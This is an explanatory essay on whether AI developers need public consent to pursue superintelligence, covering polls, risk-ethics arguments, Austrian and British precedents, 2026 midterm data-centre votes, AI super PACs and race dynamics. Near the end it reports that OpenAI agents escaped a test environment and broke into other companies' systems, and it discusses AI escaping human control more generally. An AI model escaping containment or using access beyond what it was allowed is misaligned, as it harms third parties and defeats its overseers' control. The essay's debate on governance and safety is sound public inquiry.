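Surveys show that people accept some uses of AI and reject others. Although 72 percent of Americans in the Rutgers survey had used AI, fewer than one in ten would let it decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. In Annenberg's survey, most heavy users opposed new data centres in their area, though the services they use depend on data centres. Using AI therefore doesn't imply support for building the data centres it runs on, let alone for building superintelligence.

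Another reply is that many users don't know enough about AI for their use to count as informed consent. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 percent right, compared with 48 percent for everyone, which is about what people would get by guessing between two answers. Yet 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Everyday use seems to teach people more about what a chatbot is good for than about how it works or where the technology is going. This reply is also a problem for critics of the industry, because if ignorance weakens users' consent, it also weakens the objections of poll respondents, who did no better on the quiz.

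Some people have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44 percent of employed adults used it for work and 31 percent said their job required it, so about seven in ten of those who use it at work may be required to (31 ÷ 44). Others may use it because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. People also come across AI without looking for it. Sixty percent of adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49 percent who use chatbots. But pressure can't explain most use, since 68 percent of Rutgers' respondents used AI for personal purposes.

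Even if using AI counted as full consent, it would cover only the users. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and neither do roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. If a billion people worldwide used AI, some seven billion still wouldn't have consented. If superintelligence eliminated jobs or escaped human control, it would affect them too.

Not using AI doesn't show that someone opposes superintelligence, any more than using it shows support. When Pew asked non-users for their reasons, six in ten said lack of interest was a major one, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy.

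### A daily user who votes for a pause

Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot every day to plan meals and draft emails. She thinks more capable AI is dangerous, so she votes in a referendum for a one-year pause on building it. A year of using the chatbot is worth $500 more to her than she pays for it, and the pause would be worth $10,000 to her.

| Outcome | Value to her |
|---|---|
| She keeps using the chatbot, and there is no pause | $500 |
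| She gives up the chatbot, and there is no pause | $0 |
| There is a pause, and existing chatbots stay available | $10,500 |
| There is a pause, and existing chatbots also shut down | $10,000 |

A pause on more capable systems would normally leave existing ones running, in which case her two choices don't conflict. She would vote for the pause even if it meant losing the chatbot, because $10,000 is more than $500.

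Giving up the chatbot on her own would cost her $500, which would be worth it only if it had at least a 5 percent chance of bringing about the pause (500 ÷ 10,000). As one user among more than a billion, she has practically no chance of doing that. Her vote is also very unlikely to decide the referendum, but if she is already at the polling station to elect a senator, voting for the pause takes no extra effort, so even a tiny chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile.

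Many people are in the same position on other subjects. Someone who votes for higher taxes to fund better schools doesn't usually donate to the government in the meantime. She is willing to pay if everyone does, but her money alone wouldn't build a school. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each person does best by carrying on as usual, although they might all prefer that everyone changed.

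If a billion people reason like the nurse, developers keep their customers and have more money to build the systems she fears. That is a real drawback of her choice, but it is also why she wants a rule that applies to everyone. Her position would be harder to defend if she thought using AI was wrong in itself, or if an organised boycott was close to succeeding and her leaving would encourage others to join.

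A person might use a chatbot every day whether or not they wanted a pause in AI development, so a developer would have to ask them to find out which they want. Across the whole population, use is weak evidence of opinion, since the heaviest users are less inclined to slow AI down.

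## Arguments over whether consent is needed

If using a chatbot doesn't count as agreeing to superintelligence, then companies are working on something that most people have never agreed to. That is only a problem if the companies need agreement. Many of their critics think they do, and the core of the argument has four steps:

1. Trying to build superintelligence puts everyone at risk of grave harm.
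2. Nobody may put other people at risk of grave harm unless those people have agreed to it or a legitimate process has authorised it on their behalf.
3. The people at risk have not agreed, and no legitimate process has authorised the work.
4. So trying to build superintelligence is wrong as things stand.

The first three statements imply the fourth, so a defender of the companies has to reject at least one of those three. The words "as things stand" matter because the work could become acceptable if people agreed to it or the danger went away.

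### Who makes the argument

Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, sums up the case for requiring consent with the Roman maxim "What touches all should be decided by all." It began as a rule for guardians who shared responsibility for the same child, and medieval lawyers extended it to church councils and parliaments. Samuel applies it to superintelligence, but not to AI for particular tasks, such as translation or predicting protein shapes.

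One objection is that the public understands too little about technology to direct inventors. Samuel replies that people can leave the details to others and still decide whether some kinds of AI should exist. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told Samuel that the right question for voters is "what direction do you want society to go in?"

The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute launched the statement on October 22, 2025, with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). More than 133,000 people have since signed. The launch press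 release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries a later date, March 27, 2026.

The signatories don't all describe the proposed prohibition in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the condition of public support, which would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio comes closer to this condition when he asks for the public to have "a much stronger say".

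The Statement doesn't specify how much support would count as "strong", who would measure it, or in which countries. The institute surveyed 2,000 Americans, though its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, says in the press release that AI developers never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "We did". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to count everyone except the 5 percent who wanted it developed as quickly as possible, so it would include the 11 percent who were happy with development through normal business processes.

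Some scholars go further than the Statement. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an "impermissible imposition", citing Aguirre and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Aguirre complains in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) that nearly all of humanity is "sidelined", and calls this "deeply wrong". (Rost's reference list wrongly gives the essay a subtitle that calls such development "theft".) The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends less on consent, because if they are right, building superintelligence would be a bad idea even if people voted for it.

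### Does the work put everyone at risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would say no. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision on whether to release its GPT-5 model. In the AI case, nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and both the benefits and the possible losses are vastly larger. The taxi driver also asks the passengers first, whereas OpenAI does not ask the people its decision could affect.

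OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors without a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the risk was negligible, since a gamble with a 10 percent chance of disaster turns out fine nine times in ten. But the comparison applies better to superintelligence than to any particular chatbot, because a system would have to be very capable to take control from people.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Häggström puts current levels of risk well into double-digit percentages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, doesn't think a risk of extinction below 2 percent is reason enough to halt AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other threats. Häggström's reply is that a developer could apply the same limit again to every new model. If each release carried a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

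0.98³⁵ = 0.49, or 49 percent

The risks from similar models probably wouldn't be independent, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a limit for one release is a poor guide to what a whole industry may do.

People without expertise also have to allow for the possibility that the experts are wrong. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this possibility can be the largest part of the risk they face. Suppose a developer calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. A member of the public thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the calculation is worthless, and that in that case the real risk is 10 percent. Her own estimate should then be

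0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.011

or 1.1 percent, about eleven times the developer's figure. She doesn't need to know anything about AI to reach this answer, only how often confident experts turn out to be mistaken.

Superintelligence could also harm people without killing them. Häggström expects that even if superintelligence were developed successfully, it would cause havoc in every part of the labour market. This is a less convincing reason to require consent, because businesses don't normally need permission from the people whose jobs they make obsolete, although the scale of the disruption would be new.

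Losing control over how society works would be a different kind of harm. Rost argues that even if a superintelligence had only limited powers to govern, people would be unable to follow its reasoning or effectively contest its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a person dominated if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. By that standard, a kind superintelligence could still wrong the people it governed. If Rost is right, people would have to give or refuse consent before a superintelligence existed, because their later approval would mean little if they couldn't judge it.

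### Does imposing a risk require permission?

People put each other at risk all the time without asking. Robert Nozick drew philosophers' attention to the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If everyone has an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk of harm, almost every action violates somebody's rights. Even making toast creates a tiny risk of a fire that spreads to the neighbours. Nozick considered letting people take such risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Compensation works for a dented car, but it would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be alive to pay or receive it.

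An obvious solution is to limit the right against having risks imposed on us to risks above a certain size. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a toaster burns down the flat next door, something has gone wrong with it that calls for an explanation, whereas a gun that shoots a player in Russian roulette has worked normally.

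The two sides in the AI debate would probably place superintelligence differently on this scale. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI care about people, so it could pursue other goals without malfunctioning. That makes superintelligence more like the revolver. A developer could answer that it is more like the toaster, because several safeguards would have to fail at once. Either way, the probability of harm also matters, and few people would worry about a revolver if that probability were one in a billion.

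Hansson offers a more practical solution, in which everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, pedestrians don't vote on each car that could hit them, but they benefit from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and drivers need licences and insurance.

The best answer to the objection that societies accept many risks nobody voted on is that they accept them within systems that have rules and share out the benefits. But this answer also makes the second step of the argument against the companies too strict, because the companies could do without agreement if superintelligence belonged to a fair system of this kind, such as one that guaranteed everyone access to new medicines. No such guarantee exists. A farmer in Malawi would share the danger, but no law or treaty entitles her to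 any of the gains.

Defenders of the companies can also point out that nobody asked the public before introducing the printing press, electricity or the internet. Samuel replies that those inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity, and that countries did sign treaties to oversee some technologies that might, such as nuclear and biological weapons. But governments negotiated those treaties, so they are a better precedent for government action than for a popular vote.

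There is at least one precedent for going ahead without consent. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead without asking the public, though a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but they weren't certain of that at the time. The test took place in secret during a war, and few people would recommend the same procedure for a commercial product.

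### Who would have to agree?

Requiring everyone's consent would block almost any large project. Even if only one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people would have a veto. Häggström accepts this, along with Hansson's point that anything less than everyone's consent isn't informed consent in the medical sense, because people can't opt out. He concludes that developers instead need democratic consent from the population as a whole.

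A simple majority may not be enough either. A majority can reasonably impose a tax on a minority that opposes it, since the minority can try to repeal the tax at the next election, but extinction can't be reversed. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo, which is a reason for the Statement's signatories to ask for "strong" buy-in.

Another difficulty is deciding whose majority should count. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the familiar democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have input into it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle makes it impossible to list the voters before the vote, because who is affected depends on what gets decided. He concluded that the only safe course is to include everybody whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most decisions could be nearly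 anyone in the world.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is fairly close to common sense for superintelligence, because the effects of an AI escaping human control would cross national borders. It seems absurd for smaller decisions, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool. The same reasoning gives weight to future generations, who can't vote.

### Have elected governments already agreed?

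One argument is that companies trying to build superintelligence already have all the authorisation a business normally needs, because elected governments know about their efforts and have not stopped them. American legislators have held hearings on AI, and voters can replace legislators who get it wrong. On this view, the companies' critics have failed to win a majority for a ban.

Most people never vote directly on medicines or aircraft, and they accept decisions made by legislatures and regulators. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* that adding more public participation to AI is the wrong response, and that making existing institutions more democratic would be better. Someone can agree with this and still think that an elected body should decide whether companies may build superintelligence.

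Failing to forbid something is different from authorising it. A town council that has never voted on a quarry has not approved it, even if everyone in town knows the quarry is operating. Congress has passed no law that permits or forbids superintelligence.

The European Union has come closer to a decision with its AI Act, passed in 2024, which bans some uses of AI and sets rules for general-purpose models. Aguirre criticises the act because it doesn't treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. A defender of the companies could cite the same fact as evidence that elected legislators considered powerful AI and chose to regulate it. But the legislators did not clearly decide on superintelligence, and the largest American developers mostly work outside the EU.

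Häggström sets a higher standard, under which consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this". Few laws of any kind could meet that standard. A fairer test for a single country would be a recorded vote by its legislature on whether to license superintelligence, after public hearings on the dangers.

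Even a vote in Congress wouldn't represent the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* starts from the fact that people consent to very few of the risks that others create for them, so defenders of those risks have to argue that people would have agreed if asked. The paper accepts this argument in some cases, but only between people who share adequate institutions, such as an American driver and an American pedestrian, who have the same courts and traffic laws. It is much harder for a company in San Francisco to claim that a farmer in Malawi would have agreed, because they don't share such institutions.

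### What waiting would cost

Around 60 million people die every year, and superintelligence might find ways to save many of them. A prohibition could therefore lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it. Aguirre concedes that a delay to cures "is a real cost", but replies that waiting preserves the option of building superintelligence later, while rushing could end everything. He adds that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits in the end, though people who die during the wait would not.

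Some rough arithmetic shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths once it existed, so that a year's delay would cost 30 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00375

or a little under 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is anywhere near Häggström's estimate and a year of safety research could remove even a twentieth of it, waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is tiny or a year's delay would do nothing to reduce it, waiting only costs lives.

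This calculation ignores who is harmed. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, makes this criticism of all sums of expected benefits, in which exposing yourself to danger counts morally the same as exposing somebody else. The criticism applies to both sides, since a woman with cancer who dies during a pause gets nothing from the greater safety of strangers.

The best reply on behalf of a pause comes from medicine. Most countries make patients wait while companies test new drugs, and some patients die waiting. A dying patient can sometimes get an untested drug early, because she risks only her own life. But anyone who tried superintelligence would be risking everyone else's life too.

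People would also lose less by waiting if less powerful AI could deliver many of the same cures. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, used about 100,000 times less computation than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Aguirre. General-purpose models have also begun to do expert scientific work without being superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow both kinds of AI, while a halt to all more capable AI would give up more of the benefits.

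### Is superintelligence the wrong subject?

Some critics of the industry want a public say over AI but distrust any argument that starts from superintelligence. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls and moderators who watch violent videos so that others don't have to. He thinks the fear also helps companies, because it makes their executives look like the only people who can manage the danger.

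In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. He argues that cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies fill the debate with talk of potential future risks.

The evidence for this distraction is mixed. O'Sullivan notes that an American executive order of 2023 placed its firmest obligations on the largest models, and that Britain set up a task force on extreme risks. But those obligations fell on the leading developers, and the American government has since rescinded the order, so fear of future AI did not reliably produce the rules that companies might prefer. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms. O'Sullivan also observes that human-level AI has been "a couple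 of decades" away since the 1950s, but this point was more persuasive before AI systems started solving problems that had defeated specialists.

He nonetheless agrees with much of the consent argument. He considers the pursuit of human-level AI a choice about values that citizens are entitled to make, and says they can make it without understanding how engineers train a model. He also wants citizens' assemblies to have "real authority" over contentious local uses, such as facial recognition. But he disputes the claim that everyone is at risk of extinction. Someone who shares his doubts could still argue for consent by starting with the warehouse worker, who was not asked either.

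### Austria and Britain ask the public

Two governments have asked the public about a disputed technology, with very different arrangements for what would happen next.

By 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but there was a bitter dispute about switching it on. Parliament passed a law allowing it to open, and on November 5 the government asked voters whether that law should take effect. Turnout was 64 percent, and 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. In December parliament banned nuclear power generation, and the plant, which had cost billions of schillings, never opened.

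Austria shows that voters can reject a technology even after their country has paid for it, and that a government can obey. But they may not have been voting only about nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. (He stayed, and won the next election.) The vote was also so close that a small change in turnout could have reversed it. Turnout was 64 percent, so only about a third of eligible voters voted no.

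Superintelligence differs from Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear reactor in two ways. First, an unfuelled reactor is harmless, so Austria could safely build it before asking the public. Aguirre warns against doing this with AI, since people might steal a finished system, or its owners might feel great pressure to use it. Second, Austria removed a danger within its borders by refusing the reactor, although reactors in neighbouring countries kept running. A country that refused superintelligence would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

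In the summer of 2003, Britain held a public debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government paid for it and an independent board ran it. Organisers held hundreds of public meetings, and about 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of these respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

The people who turned up were not typical. A separate survey of a representative sample found fewer firm opponents and many undecided people, though supporters were a small minority there too. The board had also recruited 77 people for small groups that met twice, with time in between to learn about the subject. The participants became more aware of possible benefits, for example in medicine, but also more worried about the risks.

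The government had promised to take account of the debate, but not to follow it. In March 2004 it agreed in principle to one type of GM maize, subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The objectors mostly got what they wanted, but because of Bayer's commercial decision and because supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own products. Shoppers could put pressure on those supermarkets by refusing to buy GM food, but nobody will be able to avoid superintelligence by refusing to buy it.

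*GM Nation?* is therefore closer to what AI companies have offered so far, and Zwentendorf is closer to what the Statement's signatories would need.

### What companies have asked

In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told the New Yorker that it was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" choose representatives for a new governing board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and accuses Altman of lying, because OpenAI never held such elections and its board consists mainly of current and former executives. Dropping the plan doesn't show that he was lying when he announced it, but everyone outside the company can still ask the question he raised.

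Since then, companies have consulted the public on narrower subjects. The table uses details from Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Consultation | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in its virtual-reality service |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Methods for gathering public views on the use of AI |
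| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot's behaviour |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users and their data |

Anthropic trained a test model on principles that members of the public had chosen, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. But the company was not obliged to go further. In January 2026 it published new principles for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from outside experts and the model itself.

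Neither these consultations nor Stanford's more recent forums covered whether to build more capable AI. Landemore treats the consultations as proof that large-scale deliberation can work, and asks the companies to finish what they started. Truthdig makes the more basic complaint that the companies promise democracy will flourish after superintelligence arrives, but don't let people decide whether it should arrive.

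A company could reply that it has no good way to ask the public for consent. If the public refused and only that company accepted the refusal, its competitors would carry on. If the company ignored the refusal, asking would have been worse than useless. This reply is reasonable, but it supports having someone else ask.

### Proposals for a binding say

A public decision can bind developers only if some authority can enforce a refusal. The United States has no national referendum, so it would have to change its constitution to copy Austria. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, could come closer because it lets citizens put proposed laws to a vote. But a developer could then train its models elsewhere, which is why Aguirre thinks prohibitions on dangerous AI need international agreement.

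He proposes a way governments might enforce one. They would cap the computation used for any AI system at 10²⁷ operations, which was more than any model had used when he wrote, and limit how fast a system could run. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could contain controls that shut them down unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. China and the United States would each have to decide that they didn't want superintelligence, then agree on how to check each other's compliance. The world could later go further, after strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

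Aguirre admits that the cap would weaken over time. In one study of image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed that pattern, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what had once taken nearly 10²⁹ (2.5⁵ is about 98). Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and voters who had approved the original cap would need to trust them to do it.

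Landemore's plan concentrates on finding out what people want. It has three stages, so that something would exist even if time ran out:

- Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it.
- People would then discuss the results with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
- Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve or replace the earlier text.

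People could use this process to say that superintelligence should not exist, which the companies' earlier consultations didn't allow. But the process would begin on the companies' own products, and Landemore acknowledges that the models summarising people's answers have biases. A comparison by The Economist found that AI models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. The first stage would also miss people who don't use chatbots, who may be the most likely to object.

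The result would not be legally binding either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Governments that refused to take part might lose access to chips or joint research. She admits that many countries break the declaration every day. Partial compliance with a rule against torture still spares many people, but a single developer that ignored a rule on superintelligence could be enough to cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

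A treaty could go further by making the Statement's condition about public support part of the law. It would prohibit superintelligence and specify the vote needed to lift the ban. If lifting it required votes from countries with two-thirds of the world's population, India and China could block it together, because they have about 35 percent. If it required only half, they could not block it alone, and more than three billion people might have to live with a risk they had voted against.

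Counting countries this way also assumes that each government reports its people's views honestly. China doesn't hold free national elections, so its government's answer would show only what its leaders wanted. An assembly chosen by lot from the whole world, like the one Landemore and Audrey Tang propose for the pace of AI, partly avoids this problem because its members wouldn't represent governments. But its organisers would still need permission to recruit people in China, and those people would need to be able to speak freely and go home afterwards.

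## Why development continues, and where opposition has changed decisions

In the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. None of the measures concerned how capable AI should become, and companies continued building more capable models.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Politicians have little reason to act on an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote. Estimates of AI's salience, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues, range from 3 to 57 percent in 2026, depending on the question. The table uses figures from several polls collected in Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), plus one figure from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

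| Poll | Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56 |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were a crucial factor | About 25 |
| TrueDot, October | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced my vote | 57 or 33, depending on the wording |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres were the most important issue in my vote | 3 |
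| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3 |

In an experiment on 1,952 registered voters, the polling firm TrueDot asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33 percent of that half said they had. The 24-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. Many people seem to say an issue influenced them when asked how much it mattered, but not when they can easily say it didn't.

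OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and had an interest in the issue looking small. But NBC's October poll also found that 3 percent named data centres as the top issue. In NBC's exit poll, far more voters called government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent) crucial or major factors than said the same of AI and data centres.

Reason argues that even 3 percent matters, because nobody would have named data centres in 2024. It adds that voters who chose the cost of living may have been thinking partly of electricity bills, which they expect data centres to raise. Lundry also thinks bills explain much of the anger. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15 percent named harms from AI. If Lundry is right, cheaper electricity would have satisfied many people who voted against a data centre, and their votes are weak evidence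 of their views on superintelligence.

### Voters without a party

A voter who wants AI slowed down can't easily tell which party to choose. In September, 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. However, Climate Power, which released that poll, campaigns on climate change. The poll also asked about data centres, on which Democrats had taken a more distinct position than on AI as a whole.

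Some Democrats who opposed data centres won important races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats did well across the country, and Reason cites an analysis in which those who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Candidates may have used the issue most where they were already struggling, so the analysis doesn't show that the issue lost them votes.

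Party loyalty also limits the effect of opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans (62 percent, according to Lundry) opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Someone who agrees with a candidate on taxes and immigration won't usually switch candidates over a data centre, and is probably even less likely to do so over a technology that doesn't exist yet.

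### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors spent $79 million through super PACs on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two networks with opposing aims.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

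The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a winner who opposed regulation.

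In the general election, the industry mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

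White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the $250 million spent, including $64 million in Ohio, where Brown won despite it. Many of the losing candidates were also Republicans, in a bad year for their party. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races, but its effect can't be separated in the results from that of everything else voters disliked.

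AI money in politics may have achieved more than OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in October, when he said it was clearly not working. White describes a strategy of giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which may buy goodwill from the people who later write the laws. Legislators might also avoid the subject for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Neither effect would show up in election results, so lobbying could still have blocked popular laws.

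### State laws and the president

The industry has failed at least twice to get Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57 percent opposed the second attempt and 19 percent supported it. Even among Trump voters, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 to 25 percent. Public opinion probably wasn't decisive, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected.

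In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the existing laws remained in force unless a judge struck them down.

Trump's statements about the danger of AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", in a speech reported by Bloomberg.

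His administration has nonetheless supported some safety measures. Amodei mentions a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommends letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These steps could make development safer, but none requires a company to slow down.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They could then pass a bill that Trump opposes, but he could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats also disagree about how much to worry about China. Majorities of the public and of Congress could therefore want a limit on AI and still not get one before 2029.

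### Why one company doesn't stop

A company that stopped building more capable models would still have to pay for its data centres, and its customers could move to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so investors have a lot at stake too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown in September.

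Companies and countries often justify continuing to develop AI by saying that someone else would take the lead if they stopped. Invented scores make the argument easier to follow. Two rivals face the same choices and the same scores, and a higher score is better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 1 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, racing gets you a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if your rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if your rival races. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2, although you would both have preferred the 3 from pausing together.

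The table supports a joint pause if the two sides can make a binding agreement, and supports racing only if they can't. It also ranks falling behind as the worst outcome, which is wrong if losing control of superintelligence would kill both sides.

A short pause by one company may also set it back less than the argument suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers afterwards. However, public opinion didn't cause this pause, and a few weeks' delay after an accident is much easier to recover from than an open-ended halt.

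### A model in which pausing can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a country would choose to pause AI development out of self-interest. Two of the seven researchers, including Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they may favour the conclusion. The result follows from stated assumptions, so readers can check it and change the assumptions they doubt.

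In the model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A country that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses accepts no such risk and can still reach superintelligence first, so "pausing" works more like slow, careful development than a permanent ban.

A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries C, measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good. Each country's expected payoff is

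payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

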